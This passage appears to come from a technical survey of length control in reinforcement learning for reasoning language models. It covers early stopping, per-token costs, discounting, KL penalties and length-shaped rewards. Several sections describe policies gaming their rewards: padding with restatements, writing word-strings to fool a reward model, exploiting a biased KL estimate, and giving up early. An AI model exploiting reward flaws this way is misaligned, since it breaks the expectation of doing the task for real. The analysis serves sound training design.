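A deviation loses 90% of its weight in $z_t$ within 22 tokens, so the rule reacts to a recent run of unlikely tokens and not to the whole history of the answer, although Li and colleagues call $z_t$ cumulative. The rule is also slow to detect confident mistakes, as they acknowledge, because the regret is zero whenever the wrong token is also the most likely one.

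They trained two models on mathematics problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Model size | Method | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Rollout tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | PPO | 23.02% | 68.43% | 79.65% | 1,070 |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO | 24.37% | 70.23% | 80.28% | 1,224 |
| 1.5 billion | ESPO | 23.87% | 71.87% | 81.53% | 928 |
| 7 billion | PPO | 45.25% | 82.94% | 85.43% | 1,072 |
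| 7 billion | DAPO | 45.57% | 83.76% | 85.95% | 1,035 |
| 7 billion | ESPO | 46.28% | 85.83% | 87.42% | 839 |

ESPO generated 13% fewer tokens than PPO with the smaller model and 22% fewer with the larger one. The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker. ESPO scored about one point higher than PPO on AIME 2024, which is within the sampling noise of a 32-attempt average on that test. On the other two tests, it scored 1.9 to 3.4 points higher than PPO at both model sizes.

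Li and colleagues also stopped answers at random positions, at the same rate as ESPO, to check that the benefit didn't come just from shorter rollouts. The average rollout was about as long (3,342 tokens, compared with 3,278 for ESPO), but the larger model scored 42.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.3% for ESPO. The regret rule therefore chooses stopping points better than chance. However, random stopping also gives a reward of −1 to many sound answers, so the control measures the damage from false failure labels along with the effect of shorter rollouts.

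The incomplete versions of ESPO also did badly, all scoring below plain PPO's 45.25%. The score was 43.7% without the failure reward, 44.2% without the warm-up period, and 44.0% or 44.8% when the only criterion was the critic's value or regret, respectively. On this test, only the complete version of ESPO improved on PPO, and chance could explain the margin.

Some of the stopped answers would have been correct. To count them, the researchers let the smaller model finish its answers and excluded the text after each stopping point from the loss. They report a false-stop rate of 2.7%, but define it in one place as a share of all answers and in another as a share of the answers that would have been correct. At the target rate, about 128 of the 512 answers in a step stop early. On the first definition, about 14 of those 128, or 11%, would have been correct. On the second, if half of all answers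 would have been correct, about 7 of the 128 would have been, or 5%.

A fixed target rate could make this worse as the model improves. If 90% of answers would be correct and the controller still stopped 25%, at least 15% of all answers would be correct but marked as failures. The penalty could also teach the policy to avoid unlikely tokens instead of mistakes, because unlikely tokens trigger the stop. However, the smaller model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over tokens, fell more slowly with ESPO than with PPO, which is evidence against this second problem.

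### Several problems in one episode

A short token limit wastes less computation if a cut-off answer can still earn some reward. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (October 2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues put three mathematics problems into one prompt and had the model solve them in order within a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. The episode is cut off if it reaches the limit, but every correct result before that point still counts. The accuracy reward is the number of correct results divided by three, so skipping a difficult problem cannot raise the average.

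Their example has four answers to the same three problems. All four reach the limit before finishing the set. The last column adds GRPO's division by the standard deviation:

| Answer | Correct results before the cut | Accuracy reward | Reward − mean | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | +1/3 | +1.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

With one problem per episode, four answers cut off before a result would all earn 0 and give GRPO no signal about accuracy. Here, with several problems per episode, GRPO can still assign the third answer a higher advantage than the first. This works only if the trainer doesn't mask cut-off answers, because masking would remove all four from the loss.

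The group is useful only if its answers differ in the number of correct results. If $P(c)$ is the probability of $c$ correct results, and the $K$ answers are independent samples, the probability of a difference is

$$1 - \sum_{c=0}^{3} P(c)^K$$

If each answer has probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 of getting zero, one and two results correct, the probability that four independent answers don't all get the same number correct is 0.93. If the limit is too short for even the first problem, every answer gets zero correct and this probability is 0.

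The shared limit also discourages unnecessary reasoning without a separate length penalty. For example, extra checking might raise the chance of solving the first problem by 10 percentage points. If enough tokens remain for the other problems, the average reward rises by 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If the checking uses up the tokens for the third problem, which the model would have solved half the time, the average reward changes by (0.1 − 0.5)/3, or about −0.13. Training therefore favours checking only when it gains more correct answers than it loses, on average.

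This creates its own bias, because problems late in the prompt are the most likely to run out of tokens, and a long first solution can leave none for the rest. Credit is also less precise, because each token receives the advantage of the whole episode. A correct solution to the first problem becomes less likely if the model fails the other two and the episode's reward falls below the group average.

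Yang and colleagues compared the number of tokens used per training step with that of ordinary GRPO at one problem per episode and a limit of 32,000 tokens. It fell by 82% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 975,464 to 174,957, and by 79% for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 793,832 to 165,788. During the larger model's training, the average episode length fell from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509.

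On single problems, the models' average accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.7% and from 68.8% to 69.7%. These gains are relative to the models before training, not to the models that GRPO trained at the longer limit. Each step took much less computation, but the experiment doesn't show how much computation either method needs to reach the same accuracy.

### Stops that the model proposes

Unlike ESPO, which stops answers that look like failures, *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stops answers that have already succeeded. The paper reports that in 71% of reasoning texts the final answer was settled by the halfway point, so much of the remaining text was redundant.

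They first fine-tuned a model to write a special stop marker inside its reasoning. To make the training examples, they interrupted existing reasoning after each sentence and forced the model to answer. If that answer matched the model's final answer, they inserted the marker at that point, up to five times per example.

During reinforcement learning, the model uses a marker to propose stopping its reasoning. The training system tests the proposal by closing the reasoning at that point, having the model answer, and comparing the answer with the known solution. If the answer is correct, the episode ends there. Otherwise, the reasoning continues as if the test had not occurred. The reward for a proposal is weighted 1/4 for correct use of the format, 1/4 for stopping early, and 1/2 for accuracy. Only the accepted proposal can receive the part for stopping early.

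Checking the result against the known solution avoids ESPO's false failures, but it gives the policy several chances to be right, as does a verifier that accepts any correct boxed answer. At deployment there is no known solution, so a small classifier uses the model's token probabilities to predict whether the model's answer would still change. The classifier accepts a stop if its score is at least 0.9.

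The table compares ordinary GRPO with the classifier alone and with the complete method:

| Test | GRPO | Classifier alone | ESTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medicine) | 78.1%, 2,732 tokens | 76.8%, 549 tokens | 77.1%, 388 tokens |
| JAMA (medicine) | 57.8%, 2,634 tokens | 56.6%, 419 tokens | 56.1%, 352 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 94.0%, 3,962 tokens | 93.2%, 2,019 tokens | 93.8%, 635 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0%, 9,871 tokens | 66.7%, 3,045 tokens | 70.0%, 3,788 tokens |

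On average, ESTAR reduced length from about 4,800 tokens to 1,290 and accuracy from 74.9% to 74.2%. On the medical questions, the classifier alone produced most of the reduction in length. Training made the largest difference on MATH-500, but Wang and colleagues also drew their fine-tuning examples from it, so this result is weak evidence of how well training works on new problems. On AIME 2025, the accuracy gain over the classifier alone was one problem out of 30.

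### When the ending decides the reward

Stopping an episode early can produce the wrong reward when the reward depends on how the episode ends. For example, a programming agent may make nine edits that leave the tests failing and a tenth that makes them pass. If the system stops it after the eighth and records a failure, training discourages a search that was about to succeed. In a mathematics solution, a wrong step is often an earlier sign that the attempt will fail. Gholipour and colleagues found no demonstration that these stopping rules transfer to agent tasks whose reward is decided late, and the ESPO paper leaves such tasks to future work.

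The failure the survey cites comes from on-policy distillation, where a teacher scores every token and a shortened episode needs no final reward. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained students on only the first part of each answer. This worked well in mathematics. With training answers cut to 10% of the maximum length (1,536 tokens), one student averaged 53.3% on three tests, compared with 54.8% after training on full answers. Another averaged 74.1%, compared with 73.0%. Training took about five hours for each student, instead of 30 and 40 hours.

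They then tried the same method on a simulated control task of up to 50 steps, in which a small network has to steer around an obstacle and reach a target:

| Part of the episode used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First 10% | 0% |
| First 20% | 0% |
| First 25% | 93% |
| Short at first, then longer | 100% |
| All of it | 100% |

The network can learn the initial direction from the first few steps, but not the later turn around the obstacle. Adding only two or three steps produced the jump from 0% to 93%, so a cut can look harmless at one length and ruin the result at a slightly shorter one. Only the permanent cut failed, although Gholipour and colleagues attribute the failure to both of the paper's methods. The student whose episodes grew longer during training succeeded every time.

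The reason for this failure also applies to reinforcement learning on text, where it is more serious, although the percentages from this toy task with a teacher don't carry over. The student failed even though the teacher scored every step it took. A language model that learns from a single final reward would receive no score for the missing part and no practice at deciding when to stop.

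## Rewards and costs that build up with every token

Trainers can also discourage long answers without cutting them off, by attaching a small cost to every token. If the cost is $c$ per token and the answer earns a final reward $R$, the undiscounted return is

$$G = R - cT$$

A positive $c$ penalizes each token, and a negative $c$ rewards it. The formula covers only penalties that grow in proportion to length. Trainers also add curved or stepped functions of the total length to the final reward.

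### A bonus for every token

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every token earns a bonus of 0.0001. A correct answer of 500 tokens then has a return of 1.05, and a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens has a return of 2. The policy gets the highest return by never stopping, so its answers grow until they reach the length limit.

Trainers rarely reward a model for each token on purpose, but other rewards can have the same effect. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes a boat-racing game in which an agent earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never finished the race.

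In text generation, the equivalent is a reward model that scores every step of a solution, combined with training that adds up the scores. If three steps score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, their sum is 2.4, and adding three harmless restatements that score 0.9 each raises it to 5.1. The survey cites work that substantially reduced this kind of exploitation by replacing the sum with the minimum of the future rewards. In the example, the minimum stays at 0.7 however many restatements the policy adds.

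### The break-even rule for a cost

Now let $c$ be positive, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At some point in an answer, the policy can stop and be right with probability $q_0$, or write $\Delta T$ more tokens and be right with probability $q_1$. Continuing has the higher expected return if

$$q_1 - q_0 > c\,\Delta T$$

With a per-token penalty of $c = 0.00005$, another 2,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1, so they must raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points to increase the expected reward. If they raise it by only 8 points, training makes the model more likely to stop before generating them, even though the longer answer is more likely to be correct, which is all the verifier checks.

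The cost therefore sets an exchange rate between accuracy and length. Take a problem on which accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, following $q(T) = 0.8\,(1 - e^{-T/2000})$. The best length is the one at which an extra token adds exactly $c$ to the accuracy:

| Cost per token | Best length | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 5,545 | 75% | 0.61 |
| 0.00005 | 4,159 | 70% | 0.49 |
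| 0.0001 | 2,773 | 60% | 0.32 |
| 0.0002 | 1,386 | 40% | 0.12 |
| 0.0004 or more | 0 | 0% | 0 |

### When stopping at once pays better

On this curve, even a short attempt has some chance of success. Many problems give almost no chance until the solution is nearly complete, and then a cost per token can make every attempt look bad. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time and needs 4,000 tokens for each attempt, its average return at $c = 0.00005$ is

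$$0.15 - 0.00005 \times 4{,}000 = -0.05$$

An immediate wrong answer has a return of almost exactly 0, so training favours giving up. The model might have reached an accuracy of 60% with practice, for a return of 0.4, but it gets less practice as it learns to stop earlier.

GRPO's comparison within a group does not prevent this. Suppose one of eight answers is correct, six are wrong after 4,000 tokens, and one stops immediately. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.59 and the six long failures get −0.46 each, but the one that stops immediately gets +0.15. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the cost alone determines the advantages. For four wrong answers of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 tokens, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive $c$, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A very small cost therefore doesn't help on problems that the model never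 solves.

A larger gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers makes the model less likely to fall into the trap of stopping at once. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0, a 4,000-token attempt with a 15% chance of being right has an average return of 0.15 − 0.85 − 0.2 = −0.9, which is better than the −1 for stopping at once. The accuracy at which such an attempt is as good as stopping falls from 20% to 10%.

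Fatemi and colleagues advise against step penalties because a model might end its answer early to limit the total penalty instead of solving the problem. They warn that this creates strong local optima, meaning policies that small changes can't improve although much better ones exist. They also doubt that one penalty can suit all problems. For example, a penalty of 0.00005 per token leaves a correct 20,000-token solution with no net reward. Lowering the penalty to 0.00001 makes that solution worthwhile, but then 500 unnecessary tokens on an easy problem reduce the reward by only 0.005.

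### Discounting the final reward

A discount factor below 1 also makes long answers worth less, but it multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it. From the first token, an answer with a single final reward has the return

$$G = \gamma^{\,T-1} R$$

At $\gamma = 0.9999$, a correct answer is worth 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000.

If wrong answers earn 0, discounting alone never makes an immediate wrong answer better than an attempt that might succeed. A wrong answer is worth 0 at any length, while an attempt that succeeds with probability $q$ after $T$ tokens is worth $q\gamma^{T-1}$, which is positive. The attempt with a 15% chance of success, which had a return of −0.05 under the step cost, is worth about 0.12 at $\gamma = 0.99995$.

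With discounting, an extra $\Delta T$ tokens are worthwhile if they multiply accuracy by more than $\gamma^{-\Delta T}$. For 2,000 tokens at $\gamma = 0.99995$, this factor is about 1.105, so an accuracy of 80% needs to rise to above 88.4%, while an accuracy of 10% needs to rise only to above 11.1%. With the step cost of 0.00005, accuracy must rise by 10 percentage points in both cases.

Discounting can still favour a quick guess over a better answer. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, a guess that takes 100 tokens and is right 20% of the time has an expected discounted return of 0.198, while a solution that takes 10,000 tokens and is right half the time has one of 0.184.

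The guarantee also depends on the reward for a wrong answer. If a mistake receives −1, discounting shrinks the penalty to −0.37 after 10,000 tokens, so a policy that is likely to fail gets a higher return by delaying the end of the episode. If a reward model gives mediocre answers positive scores, a mediocre answer now can have a higher return than a good one later.

Fatemi and colleagues prefer discounting to step penalties because it creates no misleading local optima, but they warn that it shortens the policy's horizon. A correct answer after 50,000 tokens is worth only 0.007 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, and a model trained with PPO may not learn to value it. They recommend lowering PPO's $\lambda$ parameter instead, which changes how strongly the final reward reaches earlier tokens without changing the value of the answer.

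Plain GRPO partly cancels the shrinkage. If the only correct answer in a group of eight takes 10,000 tokens, its reward is 0.37, but its advantage is 2.65, the same as for an undiscounted reward of 1. When several answers are correct, discounting favours the shorter ones. If two of the eight are correct, at 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, their advantages are 2.43 and 0.68, compared with 1.73 each at $\gamma = 1$.

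### When a discount and a step cost agree

The two methods are closely related, as a comparison of one step shows. Let $V$ be the expected return after the next token. The expected return before that token is $V - c$ with a step cost and $\gamma V$ with a discount. Since $\gamma V = V - (1-\gamma)V$, they are equal when

$$c = (1 - \gamma)\,V$$

A discount thus works like a step cost that scales with the chance of success. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, each token lowers the expected return by 0.0001 when success is certain, by 0.000015 when its probability is 15%, and by nothing when it is impossible. The discount therefore never pushes the policy to abandon an attempt that might succeed.

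For complete answers, the agreement needs small values of $(1-\gamma)T$. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, expand the average discounted reward near $\gamma = 1$. If $q$ is the accuracy and $L$ the mean length of the correct answers, the result is

$$J_\gamma \approx q\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L - 1)\big]$$

The corresponding average with a step cost is $q - c\,[\,qL + (1-q)L_{\text{wrong}}]$, where $L_{\text{wrong}}$ is the mean length of the wrong answers. With $c = 1-\gamma$, the main difference from discounting is the penalty for wrong answers, $c(1-q)L_{\text{wrong}}$. Discounting and a step cost therefore rank equally accurate policies the same way if the policies' wrong answers have the same mean length.

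Ayoub and colleagues describe a small step cost as equivalent to discounting in this setting, but the difference can matter in practice. Suppose two policies are both right 60% of the time, with correct answers of equal length. One ends its failed attempts after 2,000 tokens, and the other after 20,000. Discounting gives both policies the same return, but a step cost of 0.00001 per token makes the second policy's return 0.072 lower.

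Discounting and step costs also treat variation in length differently. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9999$, a policy that always answers correctly in 10,000 tokens has an expected return of 0.37. A policy that is also always correct, but takes 1,000 tokens half the time and 19,000 otherwise, has an expected return of 0.53, although its average length is the same. A step cost gives both policies the same expected return.

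### Training with a discount

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a mild enough discount prioritizes accuracy over brevity. They use Blackwell optimality, which means that a policy is best for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. When a verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0, such a policy has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. For a finite set of policies, there is always a threshold below 1 such that any discount factor above it selects these policies.

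In a simple case, one policy always succeeds, taking three or four steps with equal probability, and another takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time. Their expected discounted returns are $0.5\gamma^2 + 0.5\gamma^3$ and $0.9\gamma$, so the reliable policy has the higher return only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.93.

The theorem does not give trainers a usable value of $\gamma$ for a language model. Ayoub and colleagues derive a general bound for a model that always takes its most likely token in deployment, but the bound is extremely conservative. For a problem with only ten states, deterministic transitions and rewards of 0 and 1, it guarantees the result only if $1-\gamma$ is below roughly $10^{-154}$. In practice, they search for the lowest $\gamma$ that preserves accuracy on the training problems.

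Their method discounts only the reward for correctness, and only by the number $K$ of tokens inside the reasoning tags:

$$R_{\text{total}} = \gamma^K R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Discounting the entire response lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes dropped formatting tags that the verifier needed or left zeros out of long numbers.

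They also add a KL penalty against a reference model, which they periodically replace with the current policy. The penalty slows the change in length. They warn that without something to slow it, a policy can collapse, meaning it learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason.

They trained four models with GRPO, with and without the discount. Because discounted answers are shorter, they adjusted the number of answers per prompt where necessary to give both versions a similar number of training tokens. For each model, they reported the shortest-answering discounted version whose training accuracy at least matched that of the undiscounted one:

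| Model | Test | Accuracy, $\gamma = 1$ | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, $\gamma = 1$ | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
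| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter. The evidence that accuracy held is strongest for GSM8K and MATH, where each figure averages three training runs, each evaluated ten times. The large gains on AMC 2023 are less certain because that test has only 40 problems, so a gain of 10 points means four more correct answers. Extra answers per prompt may also have helped the discounted models.

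A further experiment varied $\gamma$ for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. The results therefore show only that a suitable discount existed for these models. Training answers never exceeded 4,096 tokens, so the method remains untested on the much longer answers of current reasoning models. Ayoub and colleagues did not train a model with a step cost for comparison.

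Yang and colleagues found that nearly all training frameworks keep $\gamma = 1$, which means they don't discount rewards. They call lower values a largely unexplored way to control length, and suggest studying how these values interact with explicit length penalties. For agents, rewards can also be discounted by turn instead of by token.

### The KL penalty as a charge per token

Many trainers who set $\gamma = 1$ and add no length penalty still charge for tokens through the KL penalty. The penalty usually falls on each token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, so the return is

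$$G = R - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the policy differs from the reference model by an average KL divergence of $d$ per token, the expected KL penalty over $T$ tokens is $\beta d T$, so it acts like a step cost of $c = \beta d$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the default in Hugging Face's PPO trainer, and $d = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.00005 per token. At that rate, 2,000 more tokens must raise accuracy by over 10 points to increase the expected return.

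The KL penalty can be large even for short texts. In two of the summarisation runs by Huang and colleagues, the summed KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which at $\beta = 0.05$ reduced the reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the penalty was roughly 0.05 to 0.08 per token. The policies still wrote strings of words without spaces, because this raised the reward model's score by more than the penalty. A judge model preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

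Unlike a fixed per-token penalty, the KL penalty is zero while the policy still matches the reference, so it doesn't penalize long answers at the start of training. It also applies to the decision to stop, so it discourages stopping early wherever the reference would have continued. If the reference would stop at some point with probability 0.001 and the policy has raised this to 0.5, then with a KL coefficient of 0.05 the penalty for stopping there is $0.05 \times \ln 500$, or about 0.31. At 0.00005 per token, 6,200 more tokens would add the same penalty.

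*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates the two effects by splitting the summed penalty into one part for the text and another for the decisions to stop or try again. Each decision is a single token, while the text between two decisions can be hundreds of tokens long. If every token has the same log-ratio, a 200-token passage adds 200 times as much to the total as the decision that follows it.

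Averaging the penalty over tokens removes its direct link to length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends the mean because a summed penalty has an effective strength of $\beta T$ and can favour short outputs. However, a mean inside the reward can favour padding. If 1,000 tokens have an average divergence of 0.01, adding 1,000 tokens of stock phrases on which both models agree halves the average to 0.005.

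The KL penalty's effect on stopping also depends on whether the penalty is part of the reward or the loss. PPO usually puts it in the reward, so a decision to stop gets credit for all the later penalties it avoids. GRPO usually adds the KL term directly to the loss, where its gradient pulls the probabilities at the sampled tokens towards those of the reference model. This gradient treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so stopping gets no credit for avoiding later penalties.

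This casts some doubt on Fatemi and colleagues' suspicion that answers collapsed in length in their GRPO run on unsolvable problems because short answers had a smaller KL penalty. An unchanged policy incurs no penalty at any length, so an exact KL term would not have pushed the model away from its long answers. Errors in the sampled estimate of the divergence might have started the drift, but no experiment has tested this.

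In other GRPO runs, the KL term seems to have kept outputs close to the reference model's length. The machine translation study *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) removed the term by setting $\beta = 0$. Average length dropped at first, then fluctuated and drifted upward. Most of the improvement in translation came before length grew substantially, so the longer reasoning does not explain it.

### When the KL penalty pays the policy

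KL divergence is never negative, but trainers estimate it from sampled tokens, and the log-ratio for a single token can be negative. If the policy gives a sampled token a probability of 0.2 and the reference gives it 0.4, the log-ratio is −0.69, and the penalty becomes a small reward. These rewards do no harm as long as the tokens are sampled from the policy's full distribution, because the log-ratios then average to the true divergence.

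Generation settings that change the distribution break this guarantee. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* gives the example of a minimum length, which the software enforces by ignoring the EOS token until the answer is long enough. Suppose that at one of these early positions the reference gives EOS a probability of 0.01 and the policy gives it 0.9, while both divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. The software always samples one of the other tokens, so the estimate is

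$$\log \frac{1 - 0.9}{1 - 0.01} \approx -2.29$$

The true divergence is +3.82, mostly because of the EOS token, which the software never samples. With $\beta = 0.05$, the policy receives a reward of about 0.11 at each such position, or 2.3 over a minimum length of 20 tokens, which is a large bonus when the reward model's scores span only a few points.

The policy can collect this reward by writing text after which it would stop but the reference would not, such as an abrupt ending followed by filler. It may then stop too early once the minimum length no longer applies. Hugging Face says the policy exploits this by giving EOS a very low probability, but by its own formula that would make the estimate slightly positive. The gain comes from giving EOS a high probability while the minimum length prevents the software from sampling it.

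Top-k sampling can produce the same error. Suppose the $k$ most likely tokens have a total probability of 0.6 under the policy and 0.95 under the reference, with the same relative probabilities under both. Every sampled token then has a log-ratio of −0.46, which adds 1.15 to the return over 50 tokens at $\beta = 0.05$. This bonus grows with length, so a penalty meant to restrain the policy instead rewards it for delaying termination.

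Hugging Face warns that exploiting this error can be much easier than learning the intended reward. It recommends sampling without a minimum length, top-k or nucleus filter. Its PPO trainer also offers a different estimator, known as k3. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, it is

$$u - 1 - \log u$$

This is never negative, so it removes the bonus, but it still gives the wrong value when the sampling distribution has changed. In the minimum-length example, it gives 6.6 instead of 3.82.

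Trainers who need a minimum length can instead remove EOS from both models' distributions at the blocked positions and rescale the remaining probabilities before computing the ratio. In the example, the two rescaled distributions are identical, so the penalty is 0 and the policy gains nothing from a high EOS probability at those positions.

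## Length terms added to the final reward

A fixed cost per token charges right and wrong answers alike, at the same rate throughout. Trainers who want finer control can wait until the answer ends and then add a term that depends on its total length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write most of these designs as one formula:

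$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + w\,S(T)$$

Here $S(T)$ is the reward for the length, and $w$ determines which answers receive it. For example, $w$ can be 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. In DAPO's taper, $S$ is zero until the answer nears the length limit. Other designs compare the length with those of the other answers in the group, with a number in the prompt, or with a target that changes during training.

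### The cosine reward

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, added a length term because training without one was unstable. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on long solutions from a stronger model, then trained them using PPO with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Answers grew until many exceeded the length limit, and training accuracy eventually dropped to nearly zero.

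Their cosine reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ for an answer of no length to $r_L$ at the limit $L$:

$$R(T) = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi T}{L}\right)$$

As a correct answer gets longer, its reward falls from 2 to 1. The reward for a wrong answer rises with length from −10 to 0, but any answer that reaches the length limit receives −10. This is meant to make the model brief when it can solve a problem and think longer when it would otherwise fail. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, this reward stabilised both length and training accuracy and improved results on other tests.

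However, the same settings also reward delay. Suppose extra tokens don't change the probability $q$ that the answer is correct. Write $h$ for $\frac{1}{2}(1+\cos(\pi T/L))$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the answer gets longer. The expected reward is then

$$q(1+h) - 10(1-q)h = q + (11q - 10)\,h$$

Since $h$ falls with length, a longer answer has a higher expected reward whenever $q$ is below 10/11, or about 91%. At $q = 0.5$ and a limit of 8,000 tokens, padding an answer from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens raises the expected reward from −3.34 to −0.16. Further padding is risky only because an answer that reaches the limit receives −10.

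When Yeo and colleagues made the reward for correct answers rise with length, from 0 to 10, answer length grew explosively and the model became less able to finish within the limit. Answers were also longer when the reward for a correct answer fell with length from 6 to 5 than when it fell from 10 to 9, with the same rewards for wrong answers. They interpret this as learned risk aversion. The expected reward for a very short answer is positive only if $q$ exceeds 62.5% in the first case and 50% in the second, so the policy needs more confidence before it answers in the first case.

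### Comparisons, budgets and tightening limits

The Kimi k1.5 project measured length relative to the other answers to the same prompt. If $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, the length term is

$$S = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \min(0, \ell) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad \ell = 0.5 - \frac{T - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

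The shortest correct answer gains 0.5 and the longest answer loses 0.5. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short. The pressure to shorten answers continues however short they get, because one answer in the group is always the longest. The longest answer loses as much in a group whose lengths range from 500 to 520 tokens as in one whose lengths range from 2,000 to 20,000.

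Liu and colleagues tested a reward that also compares lengths within a group but applies only to correct answers. Early in training, accuracy fell while the total reward rose. The accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 dropped from 83.9% to between 74.4% and 78.1%, depending on the strength of the length term. They did not train a model with Kimi's formula.

L1 is a method that puts a target length $T^*$ in the prompt, which lets users choose a budget when they ask a question. One version, L1-Exact, penalizes any distance from the target:

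$$S = -\alpha\,|T - T^*|$$

The other version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

$$R = \text{clip}\big(\alpha(T^* - T) + \delta,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. (The table by Liu and colleagues prints the difference the other way round, which would reward answers for exceeding the maximum.) A correct answer exactly on target earns $\delta$, and shorter ones earn more, up to 1. This may be why the model that they trained with a setting of 4,096 tokens used only 1,245 on average. With a context of 16,384 tokens, the rewards fluctuated sharply during training, which they attribute to target lengths being spread too thinly over such a wide range.

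ThinkPrune scores answers that exceed the length limit as wrong and has no separate length bonus. It lowers the limit over three stages of training, the reverse of DeepScaleR's schedule. Within each stage, the incentive to shorten applies mainly to answers near or above the current limit.

### Four answers under three designs

Take a correct and a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens each, and a correct and a wrong answer of 6,000 tokens each. The limit is 8,000 tokens. For Kimi k1.5 and L1-Exact, correctness is worth 1 and a mistake 0. L1-Exact has a target of 6,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.0001$. The designs give these rewards:

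| Answer | Cosine reward | Kimi k1.5 | L1-Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 1.85 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Long and right | 1.15 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Short and wrong | −8.54 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Long and wrong | −1.46 | −0.5 | 0 |

All three designs reward the correct answers more than the wrong ones. The cosine reward and Kimi's penalty both favour the shorter correct answer. Among wrong answers, Kimi's penalty favours the shorter one, while the cosine reward strongly favours the longer one. L1-Exact gives the long answer a higher reward in both cases because its length is on target. With a target of 2,000 tokens, the short answer would score higher.

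The size of the length term matters as much as its direction. If $\alpha$ were 0.0003, L1-Exact would give the short correct answer a reward of −0.2, lower than the long wrong answer's 0. With the cosine reward, GRPO would give the long wrong answer an advantage of +0.07, because the short wrong answer's −8.54 lowers the group's average to −1.75. The update would then make the long wrong answer slightly more likely.

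### Length bonuses and repetition

A simpler way to encourage long reasoning is to add a bonus that grows in proportion to length:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + \frac{T}{L}$$

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced this reward, which another group had proposed. Answer length rose rapidly, and by step 54 the length limit was cutting off 52.9% of the answers. Accuracy fell because many of these answers were incomplete.

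This again adds a bonus of $1/L$ per token, where $L$ is the token limit. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, as in their other experiments, a wrong answer that reaches the limit receives a reward of 1, nearly as much as the 1.16 for a correct answer of 500 tokens.

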